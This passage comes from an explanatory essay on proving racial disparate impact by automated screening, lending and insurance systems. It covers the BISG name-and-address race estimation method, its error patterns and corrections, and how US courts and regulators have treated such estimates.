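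The trial judge never decided what the racial statistics proved. After a ten-day trial, she ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims because the landlords, not CoreLogic, made the decisions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in February 2026 in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). It held that the fair-housing organisation had no standing to sue, and that Arroyo's mother had not made a prima facie case because CoreLogic did not directly cause the refusal. The landlord had chosen the settings and made the final decision. The ruling does not affect the 2020 reasoning about population figures, but in the Second Circuit a claimant with good statistics may now have to sue the landlord instead of the company that built the tool.

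### SafeRent and State Farm

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* involved the same screening company, under a later name, but a different product. This was a tenant score whose formula the company had designed. The claimants were Black and Hispanic renters in Massachusetts who paid much of their rent with government housing vouchers. Their complaint relied on population figures showing that Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers. They alleged that the SafeRent score counted credit history but not vouchers, although the vouchers guaranteed a large part of the rent.

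In July 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability and agreed to limits on scoring voucher holders. The court approved the settlement in November 2024. At trial the claimants would have faced a problem like the one in *Wards Cove*. Voucher holders all have low incomes, so the difference in credit history between Black and white voucher holders might be much smaller than in the general population. The claimants would also have had to show how much any difference in credit history affected the gap in SafeRent scores.

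The claimants in *Huskey v. State Farm* had better evidence. Two Black homeowners in Illinois alleged that the insurer's automated fraud-detection tools subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. They relied on a YouGov survey of about 800 Midwestern homeowners with State Farm policies. Black policyholders were 39% more likely than white ones to report having to submit extra paperwork, and 20% more likely to report three or more dealings with the company before it settled a claim. Unlike a census table, which shows only who might fail a rule, the survey recorded both customers' race and how they said they were treated, so it linked the two without using the company's records.

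In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed some of the housing claims but allowed a disparate-impact claim to proceed. The judge did not have to decide whether the survey was reliable, and State Farm has obvious grounds for challenging it. Only about 150 of the respondents were Black, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points on a figure near 50%. People may misremember how an insurance claim went, and those with a grievance may be more likely to respond. Larger or more complicated insurance claims also need more paperwork, so a fair comparison would need to match them by size and type of damage. Even a real difference in treatment could come from human staff, so the claimants would still need evidence about the software.

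### From complaint to trial

Population figures can be enough for a case to survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park*, tenants challenged a rule requiring them to prove their legal immigration status. They alleged that undocumented immigrants made up 36.4% of Virginia's Latino population and 3.6% of everyone else. An appeals court held in 2018 that these allegations were sufficient for a prima facie case, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut relied on the decision in 2020. The housing department's regulation supports such claims because it covers a practice that "actually or predictably" results in a disparate impact, wording that resembles "would put" in the European directives. The department has proposed deleting the regulation,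 which would remove that support.

At trial the claimant has to persuade the judge or jury that a disparity is more likely than not. Justice William Rehnquist explained in his separate opinion in *Dothard* that a defendant can respond by attacking the reliability of the figures, offering rival evidence, or simply arguing that the figures deserve little weight. Alabama did almost none of this, and Rehnquist attributed the outcome to the state's weak defence. A company with a good statistical expert would probably contest the figures. The judge in the CoreLogic case likewise accepted that a court could admit evidence about a broad pool of potential applicants and still give it less weight because it was indirect.

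The judge's third situation also becomes harder to rely on as a case proceeds. Once a claim survives dismissal, the claimant can demand the defendant's records, and a court may ask why the claimant is still using census tables. CoreLogic argued that the Arroyos' side should have sought applicant data from the property manager. The judge rejected this argument because the claim covered many landlords and CoreLogic had not supplied a list of the properties that used its software. A claimant suing one employer or one landlord could not give those reasons. Even if the defendant's files don't record race, an expert can usually estimate it from the names and addresses they contain. In *EEOC v. Kaplan*, the agency tried using photographs instead.

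## Estimating race from names and addresses: the method and its errors

In the United States, names and addresses both help predict race, because many surnames are far more common in one racial group than in others and neighbourhoods are segregated. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines the two to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s to study unequal medical care, and lenders, insurers, regulators and technology companies have since adopted it. LinkedIn, for example, discusses it as a tool for measuring algorithmic bias in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

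BISG is fairly good at estimating how many people in a large pool belong to each group, but it is much less reliable for measuring how differently an AI system treats those groups, which a discrimination test requires.

### The formula

BISG starts from the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes, for each common surname, the share of people with that name who belong to each racial or ethnic group. BISG then adjusts these shares for the person's address, using the proportion of each group's national population that lives in the same area, which may be a county, a ZIP code or a single block. In the notation of Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, the probability that someone with surname *s* in area *g* belongs to group *r* is

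P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

where the sum runs over all the groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are white, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. A person with this surname lives in an area that is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 of every 100,000 white Americans and 1 of every 100,000 other Americans. Only the ratio of these last three figures matters, so the calculation can use 4, 1 and 1.

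| | From surname | From area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Black | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| Other | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 2.2, and dividing each by 2.2 gives the last column. An area can have this effect without being mostly Black. If Black people make up 12% of the national population, they would make up about 35% of an area like this one. The formula does not use that 35% directly because the surname shares already reflect each group's national size, and using it would count that size twice.

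A common variant, BIFSG, also uses the first name. It multiplies in a third term, P(f | r), the share of people in group *r* with first name *f*. If this person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among everyone else, the probability that the person is Black rises from 0.73 to 0.84.

Multiplying these terms is correct only if surname and area are independent given race. Once we know that someone is Asian, for example, knowing their surname must not help us predict where they live. In practice it does help, because relatives often live near each other and immigrants from one country often settle together. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) gives the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG treats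 Asian people as one group with one geographical pattern, so it gives too little weight to a Korean surname in Fort Lee.

The method also assumes that census figures describe the people in the test. The census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Even a perfect census would describe residents rather than applicants, which is also a weakness of population figures used as evidence in court.

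### Who gets the wrong label

Researchers usually check BISG against voter rolls, because a few southern states ask voters to report their race. Xin and colleagues applied the first-name variant to about 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes and gave each voter the most probable label. The rates below come from their counts.

| Self-reported group | Voters | Labelled correctly | Wrongly labelled white |
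|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | – |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

The labels are right for 81% of voters overall, but labelling everyone white would have been right for 67%. Of Black voters, 65% are labelled Black and nearly a third are labelled white. Xin and colleagues give an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who really are Black. An auditor who wants to know how many Black applicants a test will miss needs the 65% figure instead.

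More detailed addresses make BISG only slightly more accurate. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested ordinary BISG on a million North Carolina voters. BISG labelled 76.2% correctly using counties and 79.6% using individual census blocks. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival name-and-address model, gives BISG's overall error rate in Florida as 15.1%, but the errors are not evenly spread. The paper cites a finding by Argyle and Barber (2024) that BISG often mistakes members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods for white people. This matters when testing a credit model, because the Black applicants BISG misses are probably richer than those it identifies.

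Some of the error comes from the independence assumption. To isolate it, Greengard and Gelman calculated BISG's inputs from the Florida voter roll, which ruled out census errors. BISG still undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. To reduce the error, they use a standard statistical procedure called raking. They start with BISG estimates for every registered voter in a state, then adjust them repeatedly until the totals for each combination of surname and area match the voter roll and the totals for each race match a census survey of voters. In a separate comparison using census inputs, raking reduced the average error in the size of each group in Florida's counties from 10% to 4%. They have published adjusted estimates for seven states, but only for registered voters.

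Machine learning helps with names that are missing from the census list. Standard BISG software covers just under 170,000 surnames and has little information about the rest. The company Zest AI trained a model on the sequences of letters in first, middle and last names, using voter rolls from several states, so it can estimate race even for names that were not in its training data. Curiel and DeLuca (2024), in *The Power of Characters*, compared the model with BISG in North Carolina and Georgia and found that it was between 6% and 10% better at classifying individuals in most cases. They also found that it at least halved the error in Wisconsin, but that result is weaker evidence because Wisconsin does not record voters' race and the benchmark was a commercial company's estimates.

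When the aim is only to count people, adding up the probabilities works better than labelling individuals. The person in the example above would count as 0.73 of a Black resident and 0.23 of a white one. DeLuca and Curiel (2022), in *Validating the Applicability of Bayesian Inference with Surname and Geocoding*, tested both approaches on 10,000 simulated congressional maps in each of two states. Adding up probabilities gave a Black share within about five percentage points of the truth, while labelling individuals nearly always did worse. They advise researchers to expect errors of 5 to 10 points for a district. That may be acceptable for drawing districts, where the aim is to measure racial make-up, but a discrimination test also has to link race to an outcome.

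### From probabilities to a disparity

An auditor with BISG probabilities and a list of loan decisions can compare groups in two common ways. One is to set a cut-off, assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds the cut-off, and discard everyone else. With a cut-off of 80%, the person in the example is discarded because none of their group probabilities is that high. With a cut-off of 50%, the same person is counted as Black, as if that were certain. Adding the first name to the estimate would keep the person in the test even at 80%.

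The other way is weighting, which keeps every applicant. If the lender turns this person down, the auditor adds 0.73 to the Black totals for both denials and applicants, 0.23 to the same totals for white applicants, and so on. A group's estimated denial rate is its total denials divided by its total applicants.

Weighting looks like the more careful method, but it can be badly wrong even when every probability is exactly right. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the size of the error. Let *A* be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, let *Y* be 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, and let *Z* stand for a cell, meaning all applicants who share a surname and an area. Everyone in a cell has the same probability of being Black, P(A=1 | Z). Given enough applicants, the weighted estimate of the Black denial rate approaches

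E[ P(A=1 | Z) × E(Y | Z) ] ÷ P(A=1)

where E is an average. The calculation therefore gives Black applicants in each cell the cell's overall denial rate. The true rate is

E[ E(A × Y | Z) ] ÷ P(A=1)

and uses the denials that Black applicants in each cell actually received. Within a cell, the covariance of *A* and *Y* is by definition E(A × Y | Z) − P(A=1 | Z) × E(Y | Z). Subtracting the true rate from the estimate therefore leaves

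estimated rate − true rate = − E[ Cov(A, Y | Z) ] ÷ P(A=1)

The error is minus the average covariance of group membership and outcome within cells, divided by the group's share of all applicants.

In the simplest example, a single cell is half Black and half white, and the lender denies 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones. The overall denial rate is 20%. Every applicant has a 0.5 probability of being Black, so weighting gives a denial rate of 20% for both groups. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives an error of 10 points for each group, downwards for Black applicants and upwards for white ones. The estimate therefore misses the entire 20-point gap, and a larger sample would not correct it.

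Weighting therefore captures only the differences *between* cells. It understates the gap if Black applicants fare worse than white neighbours with the same surname, and overstates it if they fare better, perhaps because a lender has a programme to help them. The error is zero only if race and outcome are unrelated, on average, within cells.

An auditor of an AI system can in principle ensure that decisions don't covary with race within a cell by defining the cells by every input the model uses, since everyone in a cell then gets the same decision. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on partly synthetic mortgage data. In practice, a credit model may use income, debts and payment history, while BISG uses only a name and an address. To add the other inputs, the auditor would need to know how likely each racial group is to have each combination of them, and the census has no such figures for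 payment histories.

### What a cut-off does

Cut-offs produce errors that are harder to predict, because the errors depend on differences between neighbourhoods as well as within them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two groups of 100 people live in two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood contains 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only people's addresses and uses a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood advantaged and everyone in the poor one disadvantaged, and so finds a gap of 100 points. With an 80% cut-off, the auditor could not label anyone. Weighting gives the correct 40-point gap in this example, because neighbours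 get the same treatment whatever their race.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded the applicants' race. The public data had no surnames, so the test used addresses alone. Cut-offs exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones because they selected people in areas where their own group was heavily concentrated, and Black and Hispanic applicants in those areas had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps because most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Earlier studies with full BISG had also found exaggerated gaps in mortgage data, and the same selection of people from concentrated areas probably explains much of that.

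Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and it also increased the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller error at the lower cut-off to two opposing biases that happened to offset each other in this data, so the result does not show that a low cut-off is safer. An auditor without race data cannot know whether the biases would also offset each other for another lender, and one who wants a particular result can try several cut-offs.

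### Errors in both directions

Other data produce different errors. Using the same million North Carolina voters, McCartan and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and assigning each voter to the most likely race gave 32.5. Both estimates were far too low because Black and white voters often differ in party even when they share a surname and a block. A Black voter whom BISG mistakes for white is still likely to be a Democrat, which makes white voters look more Democratic than they are.

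Small-business lending seems to follow the same pattern. Greenwald and colleagues (2024) compared BISG with race judged from images of business owners and found that BISG understated racial gaps in loan approval. According to *STRATA*, the errors biased the measured gaps by up to 43%. People can also misjudge race from a photograph, so the benchmark has errors too.

In car insurance, Xin and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They assigned each North Carolina voter in their data the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Using self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 higher than white voters. Using each voter's most likely race, as estimated by the method, raised the gap to $3.42, although it slightly reduced the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters. The estimated Black–white gap was still too large when they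 controlled for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

Mislabelling also mixes the groups, which by itself narrows the gap between them, as it did for the hiring model in the first section. Xin and colleagues calculated that mixing alone would have reduced the Black–white gap to $1.71. The gap instead rose to $3.42 because of where the mistakes occurred. BISG tends to assign people to the group that predominates in their area, and premiums also vary by area. On this data, weighting would probably have come closer to the true gap, since two drivers of the same age and sex in one ZIP code have the same premium whatever their race.

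The same paper proves that mislabelling must shrink the measured differences between groups if about as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. It describes the two flows in its data as comparatively balanced. This overstates the balance, since 140,072 Black voters were labelled white and 82,036 white voters were labelled Black. The paper's more general result, that each label's average is a mixture of the true averages of the people given that label, does not require balanced errors.

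### Getting more from surnames

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE, short for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation. Weighting is accurate if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname and area, whereas BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area. For loans, this means that a Black applicant named Smith must be as likely to be denied as a Black neighbour named Thomas.

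Under that assumption, differences between surnames reveal differences between races. Suppose that an area has two equally common surnames, one 80% Black and 20% white, the other 20% Black and 80% white. The lender denies 26% of applicants with the first surname and 14% of those with the second. If *b* and *w* are the denial rates for Black and white applicants, then

0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 0.26
0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 0.14

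The only solution is *b* = 0.30 and *w* = 0.10, a gap of 20 points. Weighting the same figures gives rates of 23.6% and 16.4%, a gap of about 7 points. Real data contain thousands of surnames and few racial groups, so there are many more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE finds the rates that fit these equations best. For the North Carolina voters, it estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points, which is still too low but much closer to 54.6 than the other estimates. BIRDiE needs no data beyond what an auditor using BISG already has.

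McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that the new assumption fails if a decision-maker reacts to names directly, as a hiring model that reads whole CVs might. They say it also fails where surnames indicate differences within a census category. An Asian American named Gupta probably has family origins in India, and Indian Americans have higher incomes than many other Asian groups, so the surname may predict loan approval even among Asian applicants. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames roughly by national origin and checking whether the estimate changes. BIRDiE also relies on accurate BISG probabilities, so errors in the census or in BISG's independence assumption still affect it. Its success with party registration may not carry over fully to loan denials, because the racial gap in party registration is exceptionally large.

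### Bounds instead of a single figure

A more cautious approach is to calculate every disparity consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) do this in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. The auditor has two separate datasets, one linking names and addresses to decisions and the other linking them to race. Unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision, many different disparities fit both datasets, however large they are.

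An analyst can still calculate the range. If a cell has a Black share of *p* and a denial rate of *d*, the proportion of its applicants who are both Black and denied is at least *p* + *d* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *d*. In the cell that was half Black with a denial rate of 20%, the proportion can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The denial rate may have been zero for Black applicants and 40% for white applicants, or the reverse, so the gap could be as large as 40 points in either direction.

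Better proxies narrow the range considerably. For example, one cell might be 95% Black with a denial rate of 30%, and another of equal size 95% white with a denial rate of 10%. The overall Black denial rate must then be between 25% and 35%, and the white rate between 5% and 15%. The gap is between 10 and 30 percentage points, without any assumption about how the lender treats people within a cell. A claimant who could show this would have established a disparity without knowing any applicant's race.

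Real proxies rarely predict race that well. Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds on the racial gap in 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to predict race. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they were wide and always included zero. Adding income to county hardly narrowed them. Surnames and smaller areas should narrow them, but the researchers could not test this because the public mortgage data omit names. In their second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race very well and the bounds were narrow.

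An auditor can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, provided there is evidence for them. The most useful assumption for a discrimination case is that Black applicants do not, on average, fare better than white applicants with the same surname in the same area. If that holds and the BISG probabilities are accurate, the weighted gap between Black and white applicants cannot be larger than the true gap, apart from sampling error. In the example with two surnames, the weighted gap of 7 points would then mean that the true gap was at least 7 points. A weighted gap close to zero is still weak evidence that the true gap is small, since weighting also gave zero for the lender that denied Black applicants three times as often as white ones.

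## Name-and-address estimates before US courts and regulators

Most US court decisions about BISG come from voting cases. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 lets members of a racial minority challenge an election system that gives them less chance than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. They must show, among other things, that minority voters tend to support the same candidates and that white voters usually defeat those candidates by voting together. Ballots are secret and few states record voters' race, so experts estimate how each group voted, using a two-stage method. They first estimate the racial make-up of each precinct's voters by adding up those voters' BISG probabilities. They then compare precincts using a technique called ecological inference to estimate each group's support for each candidate.

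### Eastpointe

In 2017 the Justice Department sued Eastpointe, a small city on the edge of Detroit that had never elected a Black council member. The department's expert, Lisa Handley, ran BISG on the names and addresses from forms that people had filled in to vote since 2013. Census figures would have included people who did not vote, and they were becoming outdated because the Black share of the city's voting-age citizens had risen from about 21% to 37% between two successive surveys. The city asked the court to exclude the BISG evidence.

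Judge Terrence Berg (2019), in *United States of America v. Eastpointe, City of et al*, rejected the city's objection to expert evidence based on BISG, although both sides had pointed out that no federal court had yet relied on the method for any kind of claim. He cited the peer-reviewed research behind it and its use by the CFPB, the federal Medicare agency and several health insurers. His ruling was limited, because judges screen expert evidence mainly to protect juries and Berg was going to decide this case himself. He also left the city free to renew its objection before trial. The parties settled in June 2019, so no trial tested the estimates.

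Handley had run the analysis with census survey data as well, and the two versions disagreed about whom Black voters preferred.

| Estimated Black support | Census survey data | BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Owens, February 2015 | 53.4% | 94.7% |
| Williams, November 2015 | 30.5–32.2% | 79.2–87.1% |
| Lucido, November 2015 | 42.3–44.6% | 66.9–70.6% |

The sizes of these gaps are hard to interpret because the two February figures come from different statistical models, and in November each voter could choose two candidates, which the two columns seem to count differently. The order of the November candidates matters more. Estimates using census data put Sarah Lucido, who is white and won a seat, as Black voters' first choice, while those using BISG put Alexandria Bibb Williams, who is Black and lost. Berg treated the question as a factual dispute for trial. An expert's choice of data on race can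 therefore determine whether a legal element of a claim is met, even when both sides agree on the rest of the method.

### East Ramapo

A case that used BISG did go to trial, over school board elections in East Ramapo, a district north of New York City. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit approved the method's use in *Clerveaux v. E. Ramapo Cent. Sch. Dist.* (2021). Voters elected the board across the whole district, and white residents, most of whom sent their children to private religious schools, outnumbered the Black and Latino families who used the public schools. After a 17-day trial without a jury, the district judge relied largely on BISG estimates by the political scientist Matthew Barreto to find that the system diluted Black and Latino votes.

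The school district challenged the method under the *Daubert* test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993 for scientific evidence. Under it, judges consider whether others can test a method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether specialists generally accept it. The district complained that Barreto had kept no spreadsheet of each voter's estimated race. He replied that the software never produced one, because it passed the probabilities straight into the precinct totals, and the district's experts admitted that they could run his code. On peer review, the court cited an article by Kosuke Imai and Kabir Khanna that proposed BISG for this kind of lawsuit and checked it against actual turnout by race in Florida. The trial judge observed that "[t]here must always be a first time," but conceded that nobody might have used BISG at a voting rights trial before.

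The Second Circuit's reasoning on errors is weaker. The court accepted that BISG estimates match self-reported race 90% to 96% of the time, but figures like these in the health research on BISG are normally concordance statistics. A concordance of 93% for Black people means that when one Black person and one person from another group are picked at random, BISG gives the Black person the higher probability of being Black 93% of the time. BISG can do that and still mislabel many Black people, as the first-name variant did in North Carolina.

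The court also held that Barreto did not need to calculate a separate error rate, because BISG produces probabilities and the uncertainty is already "built into the model". Barreto testified that mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out in precinct totals. That is a reasonable answer for someone who needs totals, but the errors in Florida's counties show that mistakes don't always cancel out.

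The school district's expert had used census survey data on voting-age citizens, and the appeals court gave three reasons for preferring BISG. The survey covered only about a tenth of the population, its areas did not match the precincts, and it counted people who had not voted. The court considered any one of these reasons sufficient. But it was reviewing the trial judge's decision only for abuse of discretion, and the judge had stressed that BISG was "particularly reliable" in East Ramapo because the district was diverse and highly segregated. Barreto had also checked his results in five other ways. In a less segregated district, with an expert who had done less checking, a judge could reasonably decide against BISG.

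### The older surname cases

Courts had been more sceptical of surnames alone. In *United States v. Alamosa County, Colo*, Judge Marcia Krieger (2004) accepted two experts' use of Spanish surnames to identify Hispanic voters but gave the results reduced weight. Surname lists ordinarily missed 16.5% of Hispanic people and wrongly included 10.5% of others, and generations of intermarriage in this Colorado county made the problem worse.

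Krieger added that the two kinds of error do not necessarily offset each other. If her second figure means the share of non-Hispanic people who have a Spanish surname, the result depends on the Hispanic share of the population. Hispanic residents were 37.6% of the county's voting-age population, so among 1,000 such adults, a surname list would miss 62 of the 376 Hispanic people and wrongly include 66 others. The total of 380 would be almost exactly right, although about one in six people on the list would not be Hispanic. In a county where only 100 of the 1,000 were Hispanic, the same error rates would produce a total of 178.

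Later that year Judge Edith Jones (2004), in *Rodriguez v. Bexar County Texas*, went further. Two Hispanic candidates, Garza and Wilborn, had run for constable in San Antonio, and a surname count would have missed Wilborn. Jones wrote that Spanish-surname data are disfavoured without "a strict showing" of their value, and that courts should use census data based on self-identification. The remark is in a footnote, and neither side had argued that the trial judge gave the surname data too much weight. Yet the facts support it. The claimants' expert had argued that Hispanic candidates needed Hispanics to make up more than 50% of registered voters, and the estimates for the disputed precinct ran from 48.2% to 49%. An error much smaller than the ones Krieger described would have put the precinct above 50%.

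Berg doubted that these concerns necessarily applied to BISG, which uses addresses as well as names. He was right that the address helps, but it would not have helped much with Wilborn if he lived in a mostly Anglo neighbourhood.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) rewrote the test that these cases applied. Section 2 now imposes liability only where the evidence supports a strong inference that a state intentionally drew districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Claimants must also show racial bloc voting that party loyalty cannot explain. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought such a motive would be nearly impossible to prove, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). Within three weeks, the Court threw out lower-court rulings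 in two more states and sent the cases back for reconsideration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses racial redistricting rulings in Mississippi and North Dakota* (2026).

*Callais* undermines East Ramapo's holding that claimants need not prove racial motives. It does not affect the ruling on BISG, because the reliability of an expert's method is a question of evidence law. But the new requirement to control for party creates a technical problem for BISG. Suppose an expert wants to compare Black and white voters within a Democratic primary. Among people who share a surname and a block, Democrats are more likely than the others to be Black, but BISG gives them all the same probability of being Black. It would therefore tend to undercount Black voters in that primary. The same flaw made BISG badly underestimate the racial gap in party registration in North Carolina.

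The U.S. Supreme Court also wrote in the opinion that a law enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial discrimination in voting, cannot do so by "prohibiting mere disparate impact", because the amendment covers only intentional discrimination. Opponents of disparate-impact law will quote that sentence. But Title VII can apply to private employers, and the Fair Housing Act to private landlords, without that amendment, because Congress can regulate them through its power over commerce. The reasoning could matter more for state governments as employers, since their liability for damages under Title VII depends on Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which the Court reads similarly.

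### What carries over to AI cases

After *Clerveaux*, a company will struggle to persuade a federal judge to exclude BISG as unscientific. The method has a long research record, others can rerun it, and the company may well use it internally. Judges normally decide Title VII disparate-impact claims without a jury, so Berg's relaxed approach to screening fits those claims too. Housing claims for damages can reach a jury, which gives a judge more reason to be strict. Since December 2023, an amended federal rule on expert evidence has also required judges to decide for themselves whether the expert has more likely than not applied a reliable method reliably. This makes it harder to treat objections as matters of weight to consider later, as the trial judge in East Ramapo did with many of them. Courts have excluded other estimates of race in employment litigation, notably the judgements from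 photographs in *EEOC v. Kaplan*.

The argument that errors cancel out does not carry over from voting cases to AI cases. In the first section's hiring example, the auditor's errors cancelled out exactly, so the estimated racial make-up of the applicants was correct. That would have been enough for a voting expert who needed only that figure, but the same errors hid a clear failure of the four-fifths rule. In an AI case, a defendant should therefore ask how the errors relate to the system's decisions, which a claimant cannot answer by citing a 90% match rate.

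AI cases have one advantage over voting cases, since the company's records show what happened to each applicant, while individual votes are secret. The parties could ask a random sample of applicants to report their race, then compare the answers with the estimates separately for accepted and rejected applicants. This would test the relevant error directly and probably persuade a judge more than another study of Florida voters.

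Neither voting case dealt with the other parts of a disparate-impact claim, so in an AI case they are authority for little more than considering BISG evidence.

### Ally and the overestimation dispute

Regulators were using BISG before any of these rulings. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally, a large car lender, of charging minority borrowers more. Ally bought loans from car dealers, setting a minimum interest rate for each buyer and letting the dealer add a markup and keep part of it. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it from names and addresses. They concluded that Black borrowers had paid markups about 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers had, with gaps of about 0.2 points for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Ally settled for $80 million in compensation and $18 million in penalties, so no judge ruled on the estimates.

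The industry's main reply was a 2014 study by the consultancy Charles River Associates for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group. The consultants tested BISG on mortgage applications, where lenders do record race, and found that adding up the probabilities overstated the number of Black applicants by about 41%. By contrast, they reported that an 80% cut-off correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black applicants.

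Overcounting a group does not by itself inflate the estimate of harm. Suppose 100,000 Black borrowers each paid $300 too much, or $30 million in total. If the agencies also count 41,000 white borrowers as Black, and those borrowers paid the ordinary markup, the average overcharge in the enlarged group falls to about $213, but the total across all 141,000 people is still $30 million. The total rises only if the white borrowers counted as Black also paid more than other white borrowers, perhaps because dealers in their neighbourhoods charged everyone more. That is plausible, and the North Carolina insurance data showed such an effect. The consultants also argued that differences in the deals, such as where people bought cars and whether the cars were new, explained much of the gap. I think this is the better criticism, because it would apply even if the agencies had known every borrower's race.

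In 2015 Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee published internal CFPB documents that, in their view, showed officials knew about the overestimation. In 2018 Congress cancelled the bureau's 2013 guidance on car lending. That guidance concerned when a lender is responsible for dealers' markups, so its repeal did not settle whether BISG is accurate enough. The 2026 Regulation B rule does not settle this either.

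### From finding disparities to correcting them

Ally's regulators used estimated race to review loans that had already been made. In the June 2022 settlement of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the Justice Department accepted the use of estimated race in a live system. The department had alleged that Facebook's software for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex, among other attributes, even when advertisers had not asked for that. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build the new system, which it calls the Variance Reduction System.

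The system compares the users an advertiser made eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it. If Black users make up an estimated 20% of the eligible audience and 12% of the viewers, the system changes how strongly the advertisement competes for space on different users' screens, then measures again. Meta estimates race with a form of BISG and adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy. The company has said that the part of the system that makes the adjustments receives only aggregate figures, not any individual's estimated race. An outside firm was to check the results, and the court's supervision was due to run until June 2026.

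In its settlement with Meta, the department accepted BISG estimates as the basis for a remedy. BISG misses differences in treatment between people who share a surname and live in the same area, so Meta could meet its targets while some of the disparity remained.

Colorado has gone further than either federal agency by proposing to require the estimates. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other attributes. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for this. Insurers would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the variant that also uses first names, and compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups, controlling for factors such as age and tobacco use. They would have to examine the data behind any statistically significant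 gap of at least five percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums.

How well a fixed trigger like this works depends heavily on whether BIFSG understates or overstates the gap. Where weighting hides part of the gap, as it did for the two surnames in the previous section, an insurer with a true gap of eight points might measure four and investigate no further. Where neighbourhood effects exaggerate the gap, an insurer might have to investigate a difference that is mostly geographical. A cautious regulator would set the trigger low, because an understated gap ends the inquiry, while an overstated one gives the insurer some extra work.

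Massachusetts required a lender to test its models but was less explicit about the method. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending models for disparate impact, and that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest agreed to a programme of model testing and oversight. Federal law generally prevents such lenders from asking applicants about race, so in practice a lender required to test probably has to estimate it.

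### New York City's refusal of inferred data

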